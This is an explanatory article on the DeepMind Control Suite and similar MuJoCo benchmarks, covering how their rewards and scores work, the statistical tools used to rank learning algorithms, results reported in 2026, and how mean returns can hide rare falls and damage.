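# The DeepMind Control Suite and similar benchmarks: what they measure and how far they can test the robustness of a controller

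## What is a control suite, and what does its score measure?

A control suite is a fixed collection of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a humanoid figure walk, with common rules for actions, observations and scoring. Researchers use control suites to compare methods of learned control. They train a controller on each task, run it, and report how many points it collected. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) is one of the most widely used. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it on the MuJoCo physics simulator and published it in January 2018. Nearly every comparison on DMC uses the mean return, which is the total points per run, averaged over many runs.

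Anyone who wants to put a controller on a real machine also cares about robustness, meaning that the controller keeps its behaviour when the starting position, the physics, the sensors or the camera images change. They also want to avoid rare failures, such as a fall once in every few thousand runs. The scoring rules determine how far the mean return reflects either property.

### Learning by reward

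Most controllers that people test on DMC are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. At each time step, the simulated world has a state, which for a jointed body means the position and velocity of every part. The controller receives an observation of that state, such as joint angles, speeds and touch readings, or sometimes only a camera image. It then outputs an action, which in DMC is a list of numbers between -1 and 1, one for each motor. The simulator moves the world forward by a fraction of a second and produces a new observation and a reward for that step.

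The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. "Controller" is the wider word, since it also covers rules that an engineer writes by hand. One run of a policy from a starting state is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. A DMC episode lasts 1,000 steps, so:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀₀

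Learning algorithms often maximise something slightly different from the benchmark score. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, trained policies on seven of DMC's humanoid and dog tasks with a widely used kind of objective that gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones and adds a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. The benchmark score includes neither the weighting nor the bonus, though it usually rises as the objective does.

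### What the simulator computes

MuJoCo stands for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and made it open-source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page (the foundation maintains a rival set of tasks on the same simulator). The chapter of the official documentation on the underlying mathematics, MuJoCo's *Computation*, starts from one equation of motion:

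M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

The simulator has to find v̇, the accelerations of all the joints. M is the inertia of the body in its current pose. c combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal forces, and τ combines the applied forces, mainly from motors, springs, dampers and any surrounding fluid. f contains the forces that come from constraints, such as a foot pressing on the floor or a joint reaching its limit, and Jᵀ converts them into forces on the joints. M, c, τ and J follow fairly directly from the state and the action, but f is hard to find.

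Leaving out the bookkeeping, a single time step runs like this:

1. MuJoCo checks the positions and velocities for invalid or absurdly large values. Such values mean that the simulation has diverged, and MuJoCo then resets the state and raises a warning.
2. It works out where every part of the body is, how the mass is distributed, and which parts touch each other or the ground.
3. It computes the forces that depend on velocity, together with gravity.
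4. It converts the action into motor forces and finds the acceleration that would follow if nothing were in contact.
5. It solves for the contact and other constraint forces and corrects the acceleration.
6. It checks the acceleration for divergence and moves the positions and velocities forward by one time step, typically a few thousandths of a second.

Contacts in MuJoCo are soft, meaning that two colliding bodies may overlap slightly before a force pushes them apart. MuJoCo's developers defend this choice on the grounds that real materials also deform and that soft contact leads to convex optimisation problems, which a solver handles quickly. The standard alternative, perfectly hard contact with friction, leads to problems that are intractable in the worst case. One side effect of soft contact is that an object on the ground has to lift a little before it can start to slide, which the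 developers regard as negligible for hard surfaces and realistic for soft ones. For collisions, MuJoCo also replaces an irregular mesh with its convex hull, roughly the shape of a sheet stretched tightly around it. Such approximations are common in simulators, but a policy trained only in simulation learns them along with the physics.

The simulation is deterministic, so reloading a saved state and applying the same action produces an identical next state, provided that the MuJoCo version and the computer architecture stay the same. But any numerical difference between two states, however small, grows as the simulation runs, fastest where bodies make and break contact. According to MuJoCo's documentation, other rigid-body simulators and the real world share this sensitivity. A running body's feet strike the ground several times a second, so a difference in the last decimal place can in principle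 determine whether it stumbles during an episode, and so change a tester's count of failures.

### From the cart-pole to the dog

In DMC, a domain is a physical model, with its masses, joints and motors. A task defines a goal for that model by fixing the reward, the observations and the distribution of starting states. Several tasks can share a domain.

The cart-pole is a cart that slides along a rail, with a pole that swings freely from a hinge on the cart and a single motor that pushes the cart left or right. In the "balance" task, the pole starts close to upright and the policy has to keep it there. The "swingup" task uses the same machine but is clearly harder, because the pole starts out hanging down and the policy has to swing it up by moving the cart, then catch it at the top.

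Two-dimensional runners such as the cheetah, which has six motors, are further up the scale. The humanoid moves in three dimensions, has 21 actuators (motors or similar devices) and comes with tasks for standing, walking and running. The dog has 38 actuators and tasks that include trotting and fetching a ball. The number of actuators is a rough guide to difficulty, because the policy has to choose a value for each one at every step and most combinations make the body fall.

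DeepMind added the dog in 2020 as part of a larger release of dm_control, the software package that includes the suite. The package also has tools for building new bodies and tasks, a framework for locomotion tasks such as running through a corridor, and manipulation tasks in which a robot arm handles snap-together bricks. DeepMind kept the Control Suite as a standard set of tasks for benchmarking. The package is still maintained, and its download page lists version 1.0.53.

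### How the points add up

Each step of a DMC task earns a reward between 0 and 1, except in one domain that is based on a textbook problem in control theory and that published comparisons seldom include. The return over 1,000 steps therefore lies between 0 and 1,000, and this common scale is a large part of DMC's appeal.

Some tasks have sparse rewards, which are either 0 or 1. The sparse cart-pole pays 1 when the pole is within about six degrees of vertical and the cart is near the middle of the rail, and 0 otherwise. Most tasks have smoother rewards, and DMC builds these with a helper function called tolerance(). The task designer gives it a measured quantity, a range of acceptable values (the bounds) and a distance (the margin). Inside the bounds the function equals 1. Outside them it falls away along a curve of the designer's choosing, and the margin sets how quickly. With the default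 bell-shaped curve and the default settings, the formula comes to

tolerance = 0.1^((d/m)²)

where d is the distance from the nearest bound and m is the margin. One full margin outside the bounds, the function has dropped to 0.1.

For example, DMC counts the humanoid's head as high enough at 1.4 metres, with a margin of a quarter of that height, or 35 centimetres. The function gives 1 at or above 1.4 metres, about 0.56 at 1.225 metres (half a margin too low), 0.1 at 1.05 metres, and only 0.0001 at 70 centimetres. A second term grades how upright the torso is. ManiSkill, a separate collection of simulated robot tasks, has its own version of this humanoid. Its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* has the same two terms, including the quarter-height margin. The uprightness term there falls linearly from 1, for a torso within about 26 degrees of vertical, to 0 for a torso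 that is upside down.

Since each term lies between 0 and 1, the designer can multiply or average several of them and stay within that range. A product is close to zero whenever any single factor is, so a humanoid lying on the floor gets almost no reward however fast it moves, whereas an average would give it partial credit.

The cheetah has a simpler reward, which is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, with a floor at 0 and a cap at 1. A cheetah that runs at a steady 8 metres per second earns 0.8 per step and scores about 800, or slightly less because it has to get up to speed first. It would score about 1,000 at 10 metres per second, and no more at 12. The formula contains no term for posture, so a cheetah that skidded along on its back at 8 metres per second would also score about 800.

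Equal scores on different tasks do not necessarily reflect equal skill, even though the tasks share a scale. The humanoid is again the clearest example. Its "walk" task gives full reward for any speed from 1 metre per second upwards, while "run" requires at least 10. A policy that kept the humanoid upright at a steady 3 metres per second with little effort would score close to 1,000 on "walk" but only a little over 400 on "run". A policy that only stood still would score about 167 on "run", because the task gives a sixth of its full reward when the humanoid is upright but not moving. A score of 150 on "run" can therefore come from a policy that has learned to stand but not to run.

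DMC draws a new starting state at random for each episode. In some domains the variation is slight, but the humanoid starts in a random pose and orientation, so a good policy often has to get up before it can walk. Masses, friction and motor strength stay the same across episodes, and the sensors have no noise unless a tester adds some. The mean return is therefore an average over starting states with the physics held fixed.

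The other rule is that a fall does not end the episode. A humanoid that trips at step 400 receives close to no reward while it is down, but starts receiving reward again if it gets up. If it gets up within 50 steps, it loses around 50 points out of 1,000, and the return alone does not show whether it lost them by falling or by, say, walking slightly too slowly.

### How the Gym tasks differ

The other widely used MuJoCo tasks come from Gym, a software library that OpenAI released in 2016. The Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the library as a maintained common interface between learning algorithms and environments. The library offers eleven MuJoCo tasks, some of which share names with DMC's domains. The humanoid in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* task takes 17 action values and gives the policy 348 observation values, while DMC's humanoid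 takes 21 and gives 67. Because the two humanoids differ, scores on them are not interchangeable.

The scoring differs more than the bodies do. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, the reward there is the forward speed in metres per second, with no cap, minus a small cost for large actions. At default settings the cost cannot exceed 0.6 per step. The same steady speeds then give very different totals over 1,000 steps:

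| Steady speed | DMC cheetah | Gymnasium Half Cheetah, before the action cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 400 | 4,000 |
| 8 m/s | 800 | 8,000 |
| 10 m/s | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 m/s | 1,000 | 12,000 |

A Half Cheetah score has no upper limit, so it cannot be read as a fraction of the maximum, and it rises whenever someone finds a faster gait. In DMC, the reward stops increasing at 10 metres per second, which removes the incentive to go faster but also hides any difference above that speed.

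Half Cheetah never ends early, but several other Gymnasium tasks do. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* task, a one-legged robot earns 1 point per step for being "healthy", plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for its actions. It stops being healthy, and the episode ends, when its height drops to 0.7 metres or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A fall therefore forfeits any reward the robot would have earned in the rest of the episode. During training, this probably penalises failure more strictly than DMC does, but the return still doesn't show whether the robot fell. The task's official reward threshold is 3,800, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second over a full episode. A policy that hops at that speed and falls after 263 steps, roughly two seconds, collects about 1,000 points, the same as a policy that stands still for the whole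 episode.

The Farama Foundation's threshold for Hopper would be a poor score on Half Cheetah, and no fixed rule converts scores on one task to scores on the other. Averaging over the Gymnasium tasks therefore requires choosing how to rescale each task's scores, and that choice can affect which algorithm ranks highest.

These tasks also contained small errors for years. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement lists bugs that version 5 fixed. In earlier versions, the robots that earn a bonus for being healthy received it even on steps when they were unhealthy, and one walking robot's left foot had about twice the friction of its right. Results on versions 4 and 5 are therefore often not comparable, even when the task name and the robot are the same. The announcement also describes the robot models, which date from around 2012, as unrealistic.

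### Checking the tasks against the agents

A learning algorithm raises the reward by any means the simulator permits, including ones the task's designer never thought of. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in simulation in the early 1990s, observed that an optimiser will eventually find and exploit bugs that leak energy, and even rounding errors. For example, a simulated body might gain speed by pressing its foot into the ground so that the contact solver computes too large a force. It would then earn a high return for a physically impossible motion.

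Much of the trouble comes from simulating time in discrete steps. Shorter steps make the physics more stable but require more computation, so every designer compromises on step length, and learning agents are good at finding situations where the chosen step is too long. MuJoCo's divergence check catches only extreme cases, where values have become invalid or enormous, so it would miss a modest, steady gain of energy that real physics would not allow.

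*DeepMind Control Suite* tested its tasks by running a variety of learning agents on all of them, because nobody can steer a 21-actuator humanoid by hand the way people play-test a video game. It revised each task until the physics looked stable and free of exploits and at least one agent solved the task in the intended way. Tasks that some agent could solve went into the benchmarking set, and the rest went into a set of extras.

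This procedure is a good reason to trust that a high score on the benchmarking set reflects something like the intended behaviour. However, it could only expose exploits that the agents of the time could find, and later algorithms are considerably stronger. It also tested only whether an agent could do the task, so it does not show how often a trained policy fails.

### The version for graphics processors

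The original DMC runs on ordinary processors. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, rebuilt most of it for graphics processors (GPUs), which makes training much faster because a GPU can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once. Using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a single A100 GPU, they trained the cheetah at about 435,000 simulated steps per second and the running humanoid at about 92,000, or roughly ninety full episodes per second, including the time spent on learning. Most tasks took less than ten minutes to train.

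The port covers 26 of the 36 DMC tasks that Zakka and colleagues list. It leaves out all five dog tasks, the four in which an arm manipulates objects, and the longer of the two swimmers. The physics of the remaining tasks also differs slightly from the original. To save computation, Zakka and colleagues reduced the work done by the constraint solver in most domains, changed the time step in several, capped the number of contact points in the runners and the humanoid, and turned off contacts for the fish. These changes are reasonable for faster training, but they mean that returns from the GPU version and the original measure slightly different things. A policy that depends on some detail of contact could do well in one version and badly in the other.

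Researchers currently use both versions. Thilges and colleagues used 63 tasks from Playground and two other GPU collections for the part of their study that needed many parallel simulations, and the original DMC for the dog and humanoid. Playground now focuses mainly on models of real robots, and its DMC tasks serve as entry-level exercises.

### What earns no points

The rewards for the Playground robots show what engineers add once a policy has to run on hardware. For walking robots, Zakka and colleagues start with terms for following a commanded speed and turning rate, much as a DMC task might. They then list other terms the designer can weight: the squared joint torques, the energy the motors use, the change from one action to the next, slipping by feet that should be planted, and a penalty for episodes that end early. When they trained a four-legged robot to get up after a fall, they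 also ended the episode whenever its power exceeded 400 watts. For handstands, they lowered that limit in stages to 200 watts.

DMC leaves out most of this. The cheetah's reward depends only on speed. The cart-pole and humanoid tasks include a term for effort, but its effect is small. A humanoid policy that drives every motor at full strength on every step loses at most a fifth of its reward, so it could still score 800. The term also depends only on the size of the action, which is not the same as energy, and it doesn't measure how hard a foot hits the ground. Simulated bodies don't wear out or break, so hard impacts in one episode cause no damage that carries over to the next.

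Gymnasium comes a little closer in principle, since some of its tasks subtract a penalty for contact forces. But the Farama Foundation reported that version 5 fixed a bug that had made this penalty always zero. Policies trained on the affected tasks had therefore not been penalized for hard impacts, despite the description of the reward. The bug was easy to miss because learning curves still look normal when the penalty is always zero.

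MuJoCo computes the motor and contact forces at every step to move the body, so a tester can easily record the peak load on a knee, the energy used per metre or how often the head touches the ground, and report them alongside the return. DMC's standard score includes these measurements only if the task's designer wrote them into the reward. Two policies with a mean return of 900 can therefore differ greatly in how much stress they put on the machine and how often they fall.

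## How are controllers ranked, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Published DMC comparisons rank learning algorithms rather than the controllers they produce. An algorithm's score is an average over many policies, trained in separate runs on separate tasks. Someone who needs a controller for a machine will use a single policy, and the average does not show how much individual policies vary.

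### From one episode to a suite-wide score

A typical published number takes four steps:

1. A trained policy runs for one episode and collects a return between 0 and 1,000.
2. The tester repeats this with the same policy from new starting states and averages the returns. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WarpSAC*, used 50 evaluation episodes. The average is the score of one training run.
3. The tester trains the algorithm again from scratch with a different random seed and scores the new policy in the same way. Most papers use between three and ten runs per task.
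4. The tester divides every score by 1,000 and combines them into one number for the suite.

With M tasks, N runs per task, and xₘₙ for the rescaled score of run n on task m, the simplest version of the last step is

suite mean = (1 / MN) × (sum of all xₘₙ)

N stays small because training takes a long time. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on camera images, and a single run took about 4.8 hours on one graphics card. Five runs on each of its 18 DMC tasks would take about 430 hours, not counting the training of competing methods.

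The seed controls the random numbers that set the network's initial weights and its exploratory actions, but fixing it doesn't make training repeatable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained one Atari-playing algorithm in two batches of 100 runs, using the same seeds in both, and found little correlation between the paired scores. Graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order, and training amplifies the resulting rounding differences.

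The score also depends on when training stops. In recent DMC papers, training usually stops at one million steps, which is 1,000 episodes. A ranking at that point largely measures how fast the algorithms learn, and one that scores low might score high with ten times the data.

### Two kinds of spread

Scores vary for two separate reasons. Different training runs produce different policies, and some runs never learn the task at all. Each finished policy also has good and bad episodes, because the starting state changes. Write σ_runs for the standard deviation of the policies' true average returns, and σ_episodes for the standard deviation of a typical policy's returns. The score of one run, averaged over E episodes, then has variance

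σ_runs² + σ_episodes² / E

Most published error bars show only how much this score varies from run to run. Wu and colleagues plot the standard deviation over five runs, and Kim and colleagues plot a 95% interval for the mean over five runs. With 50 episodes per run, dividing by E almost eliminates the second term.

Suppose a policy collects 937.5 in 48 of 50 evaluation episodes and nothing in the other two, perhaps because the humanoid never stood up. Its score is 900, the same as that of a policy that collects exactly 900 every time. The first policy's returns have a standard deviation of about 184, but because the score averages 50 episodes, this adds only about 26 points to the spread between runs. Using more evaluation episodes makes the score more accurate but the bad episodes harder to notice in the error bar.

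A researcher choosing between algorithms needs to know how much scores vary between training runs. Once training is over, the operator of the finished policy needs to know how much its scores vary between episodes. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Chan and colleagues on measuring variability and risk across episodes, but their own tools, which many DMC papers now use, take the score of a run as the basic unit.

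### Statistics for a handful of runs

Before these tools existed, Henderson and colleagues' influential *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) warned that random seeds and implementation details can affect which algorithm appears to win. It also gave guidelines for testing whether a difference on a single task is statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues list it among the works that exposed reproducibility problems in policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms.

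To study whole suites, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and checked how misleading a small sample of those runs would have been. The study took between six and ten years of GPU time. A reliable median score across games required closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers had assumed were enough, and hardly any project can do that many. Agarwal and colleagues released a software library, rliable, with tools meant to get more out of three to ten runs. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) still used it five years later.

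The first tool is a confidence interval from the stratified bootstrap. For each task, the computer draws N runs at random from the N that exist, allowing repeats, then calculates the suite-wide score from all the drawn runs. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the scores. "Stratified" means that the computer draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. Because the method combines evidence from all tasks, it works reasonably well on Atari with five to ten runs per game, while an interval for a single game's mean needs at least 20 to 30. With only three runs per game, even the suite-wide interval is too narrow.

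The bootstrap resamples only runs that took place. If an algorithm fails in one training run out of ten, five runs will contain no failure 59% of the time, and none of the resamples will then contain one either. The interval also applies only to repeats of the experiment on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the Atari games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider.

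The other four tools summarise the scores:

- A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every threshold, the fraction of runs that score above it. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every level. Usually the curves cross.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of all the runs, pooled across tasks. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters.
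- The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, usually 1.0. Runs above the target don't compensate for runs below it.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks, with ties counting half. It ignores the size of the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM because the mean and median had severe problems on Atari. Some algorithms score more than 50 times the human level on one Atari game, and one such game can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it does not change even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of the games. The IQM is a compromise between the two, and it has much smaller confidence intervals than the median.

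### What the interquartile mean leaves out

DMC scores cannot exceed 1,000, so no task can dominate the mean in that way. When most runs succeed, the highest quarter of the scores is close to the middle half, so removing it changes little, but the lowest quarter can be much lower.

Take eight invented training runs of algorithm A on one task, two of which failed:

35, 120, 870, 890, 905, 915, 930, 945

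The mean is 5,610 / 8 = 701. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the eight scores, so it leaves out the two highest scores and the two lowest, which are the failed runs. The IQM is therefore (870 + 890 + 905 + 915) / 4 = 895.

Now take algorithm B, which is slightly weaker at its best but never fails:

850, 860, 870, 875, 880, 885, 890, 900

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
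| Mean | 701 | 876 |
| IQM | 895 | 878 |
| Optimality gap (target 1,000) | 299 | 124 |
| Runs above 500 | 75% | 100% |
| Runs above 900 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 78 | 855 |

A ranks first on the IQM and the probability of improvement (64%), but B ranks first by a wide margin on both the mean and the optimality gap.

The IQM excludes all failed runs only if they make up no more than a quarter of the total. If A's run with 870 had also failed and scored 100, one failed run would have entered the middle half, and the IQM would have dropped to about 708.

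Agarwal and colleagues can fairly reply that they never proposed using the IQM alone. The performance profile and the optimality gap both include every run, and A's two failures show up in the profile as a drop to 75% at a low threshold. They also suggested reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which the IQM discards, though their original purpose was to track progress on the hardest tasks. The problem is more that tables have room for only one number per method, and in recent papers that number is often the IQM. On DMC, where no score exceeds the target, the optimality gap equals 1 minus the mean, so reporting the ordinary mean next to the IQM would give the same information as reporting the gap.

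Failed training runs may matter less if an engineer can train several policies and throw away the bad ones. If A fails a quarter of the time, training twice and keeping the better policy leaves a bad one only one time in sixteen. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people might work this way, but object that "train twice and keep the better policy" is a new algorithm that needs twice as much training, so a fair test has to repeat the whole procedure several times. Selection also removes only policies whose failures are obvious from the score, so a policy that falls in one episode out of a thousand would pass.

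### The DMC comparisons of 2019 and 2020

Agarwal and colleagues also applied their tools to nine published algorithms that researchers had compared on the same six DMC tasks, after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. In the original papers, researchers had claimed that eight of the nine improved on at least one other algorithm in the group. They mostly based these claims on higher mean scores per task and paid little attention to how much the scores varied.

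Agarwal and colleagues obtained the individual runs for six of the algorithms from the original researchers. They calculated 95% intervals for the mean scores across the suite, most of which overlapped heavily. They then resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat, and none ranked first on all six tasks. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

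"Spurious" may be slightly too strong, because overlapping intervals do not prove that two algorithms are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues themselves recommend calculating an interval for the difference instead. In their Atari experiments, one real improvement was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs and became clear only with more. It is safer to say that the published evidence could not support the claimed order, so readers cannot use it to tell which algorithm is better, although some of the claims may still have been correct.

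Some errors came from how scores were selected rather than from the number of runs. CURL, one of the nine, was also tested on Atari, where its developers reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training. They compared this with an older method's final performance. The highest of ten noisy measurements is nearly always too high, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored the older method in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL. The developers of SUNRISE, another of the nine, chose the best of eight settings separately for each Atari game, which could explain much of its advantage. Confidence intervals don't correct for this kind of bias, because it is present in every run.

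### Where the scores stood in 2026

Three of the 2026 papers left out the easy tasks. Kim and colleagues said they excluded DMC's easy group because of its low difficulty. Wu and colleagues used only the hard tasks, and Aghabozorgi and colleagues used 16 tasks with an emphasis on the difficult ones. The usual hard group consists of seven tasks: standing, walking and running for the humanoid, and standing, walking, trotting and running for the dog. But Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, still reported results on 20 easy and medium tasks as well as the seven hard ones.

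The most detailed table comes from Aghabozorgi and colleagues, who published it in February 2026. All of its numbers are IQMs, with 1.0 as the maximum. The methods need a short introduction:

- SAC is a standard algorithm from 2018, and several of the others build on it.
- BRO uses a much larger network to predict future reward, with strong measures against overfitting.
- Simba and SimbaV2 are network designs that keep training stable as networks grow.
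- MR.Q trains its network to predict what happens next as an aid to learning.
- TD-MPC2 learns a model of the task and plans with it.
- WIMLE, Aghabozorgi and colleagues' own method, learns a model too, but uses it to generate extra training data and gives less weight to predictions that the model is unsure about.

| Method | Seven dog and humanoid tasks, 500,000 steps | The same seven, 1 million steps | All 16 tasks, 1 million steps |
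|---|---|---|---|
| WIMLE | 0.803 | 0.897 | 0.871 |
| BRO | 0.355 | 0.864 | 0.846 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.601 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| MR.Q | 0.557 | 0.796 | 0.830 |
| Simba | 0.533 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.302 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| SAC | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.326 |

The gap between SAC and the newer methods is far too large to be explained by differences between random seeds. WIMLE and SimbaV2 both build on SAC, so most of their gain over it comes from better networks, better ways of predicting reward and, for WIMLE, the learned model.

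The order among the leading methods is much less certain. BRO ranks fifth on the hard tasks after 500,000 steps and second after a million. Lyu and colleagues mention that BRO periodically resets its networks, so its lower score at 500,000 steps may have been measured soon after a reset. Across all 16 tasks, the scores of BRO and SimbaV2 differ by 0.001.

Rankings differ between papers. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2 and reported a mean score of 0.848 for it, against 0.818 for Simba, 0.807 for BRO and 0.749 for TD-MPC2. These scores are averages over 57 tasks from four suites, only one of which is DMC, so they should not be compared with the table above. BRO ranks below both versions of Simba here, but above both on the hard tasks in Aghabozorgi and colleagues' results. Rankings can also depend on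 which tasks a paper reports. Lyu and colleagues' own method beat every competitor on the 20 easy and medium tasks but lost to Simba and BRO on the seven hard ones.

WIMLE's lead of 0.033 over BRO also deserves some caution. Aghabozorgi and colleagues took competitors' results from the original researchers where they could, so the runs come from different laboratories. They also tuned one of WIMLE's settings, the number of steps its learned model predicts ahead, separately for each task, whereas Lee and colleagues used one configuration throughout. Tuning a setting per task is legitimate when disclosed, as it was here, but it probably raises the score somewhat, for the same reason as in the SUNRISE case.

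Small differences are hard to interpret in newer work too. Kim and colleagues tested seven variants of their network, each with one component removed or changed, over three runs. On DMC the full network scored 0.467 ± 0.075 and the variants scored between 0.401 and 0.453, with similar error margins, so no single DMC comparison is convincing. The full network beat all seven variants on all three suites, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every comparison uses the same three runs of the full network. If those runs were lucky, all seven variants would look worse at once.

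### How much room is left

The interquartile mean (IQM) of 0.897 on the hardest tasks makes DMC look closer to solved than it is. Seven tasks with ten runs each give 70 scores, and the IQM leaves out the lowest 17. If all ten humanoid "run" scores are among those 17, that task has no direct effect on the result.

This is quite plausible. In a separate comparison of computing time, apparently on humanoid "run", Aghabozorgi and colleagues list only 0.561 for WIMLE after a million steps and 0.190 for TD-MPC2. Under DMC's reward, 0.561 corresponds to a humanoid that stays upright and moves at a little under 5 metres per second, about half the required speed. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast with a deliberately small network, which scored 924 on humanoid "walk", a task they describe as saturated, and 467 on "run". Controllers may never reach the full score on "run", because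 the required 10 metres per second is roughly the average speed of an Olympic 100-metre sprinter.

Controllers that learn from camera images have more room to improve. Kim and colleagues report a mean score of 0.467 on 18 medium and hard tasks after a million steps, and they state that the seven hard ones are not yet fully solved. Learning from little data is also far from solved. After 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, the best method in Aghabozorgi and colleagues' table scored only 0.140 on the dog and humanoid tasks, even with direct access to joint positions and speeds.

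On the standing and walking tasks, by contrast, the best methods score so close to the maximum that the few missing points could come from brief falls or just from slow starts.

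## What can a mean return hide?

Take a walking policy that scores 950 in an ordinary episode and 50 in an episode where it falls early and stays down. The fall is a catastrophic failure, meaning an event that the tester defines as unacceptable whatever the return. If p is the failure probability, the chance that an episode contains such a fall, then

mean return = 950 − 900p

One fall in every thousand episodes lowers the mean return by 0.9 points, to 949.1. A tester who runs 100 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no falls, in which case the measured mean is exactly 950. If there is one fall, the measured mean is 941.

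Differences between training runs are far larger than 0.9 points. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained a camera-based algorithm 40 times on each of five DMC tasks chosen for their high variability. The standard deviation between runs averaged 181 points. On the walker, a two-legged figure, it was 350, mostly because some runs never learned to walk. After several changes that stabilised the network, the walker's standard deviation dropped to 6.2 points, which is very consistent for the field but still almost seven times the 0.9 points lost to the falls.

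Recent results on harder tasks leave similar margins. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 684 to 758 for its own method on the running dog. SimbaV2's interval on the standing dog, 977 to 985, is one of the narrowest among the methods that scored well. In the walking example, falling about once in every 110 episodes would lower a policy's mean by the width of that interval.

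Ranking by the mean can also favour a policy that sometimes falls. A policy that scores 952 in ordinary episodes and falls in one episode out of 500 has a mean of 950.2, so it ranks above one that scores 950 every time and never falls.

### Averaging within an episode

Adding up the rewards over an episode also loses information. A DMC cheetah that runs at a steady 8 metres per second scores about 800, and so does one that runs at 10 metres per second for 800 steps, then flips over and lies on its back for the last 200.

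No statistic computed from returns can distinguish these two policies. If the second cheetah flips over at step 800 of every episode, it fails every time, but its returns are all about 800, with no spread and no unusually low values.

An earlier fall also lowers the return more than a later one. The walking policy earns about 0.95 per step, so a return of 50 means that it fell after roughly 53 steps. If it falls halfway through and stays down, its return is 475, and if it falls 20 steps before the end, it loses only 19 points. The drop of 0.9 points in the mean therefore depends on the falls coming early. If they came at random times, the drop would be about half as large.

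To catch such cases, a tester has to record what happens during the episode. *AGILE* (2026), a set of tools for training humanoid robots, measures how each joint moves. It also runs policies through identical scripted commands, such as a gradual increase in speed, on the grounds that comparing policies only in randomised episodes can mask failures.

### Damage that the scale cannot express

The return of a DMC task normally lies between 0 and 1,000, so a disastrous episode can cancel out at most one perfect episode. Suppose a fall destroys a robot worth 10,000 good episodes. On the scale of the walking example, that episode should score about minus 9.5 million, but DMC gives it 50.

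Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a way to work out how much risk a reward function accepts. It compares a safe default, such as leaving the car parked, with a gamble between success and failure, and finds the failure probability at which the two are worth the same:

score of the safe default = (1 − p) × score of success + p × score of failure

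They applied this to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine of the ten papers that they studied most closely gave enough detail. In seven of the nine, a drive that ended in a crash halfway scored higher than staying parked. The other two did penalise the crash more, but even the stricter one would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

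The same calculation works for DMC. On the humanoid's walking task, standing still earns about 167 points. If a successful episode earns 950 points and an early fall earns 50, the break-even failure probability is (950 − 167) / 900, or 87%. A policy that falls in 86% of its episodes would still have a higher mean return than one that stands safely in place.

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each fall. If an operator would rather have the humanoid stand still than fall more than once per thousand episodes, the penalty has to be about 782,000 points. Ranking policies by their true mean return then gives the order the operator wants, at least with respect to falls. Averaging is no longer a problem in principle, because the points reflect how bad a fall is for the operator.

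The penalty doesn't help a tester who never sees a fall. In a test of 100 episodes, the policy that falls once in a thousand still has a 90% chance of a measured mean of 950. If the test happens to include one fall, the mean drops to about −6,900. The penalised score is correct on average but nearly useless when estimated from a small sample. The penalty also covers only the failures that the designer specified.

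Early in training a policy falls constantly, so it can learn from a very large penalty not to move at all. Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously but think designers can often avoid the problem by starting from a reasonably good policy or by raising the penalty gradually to its full value.

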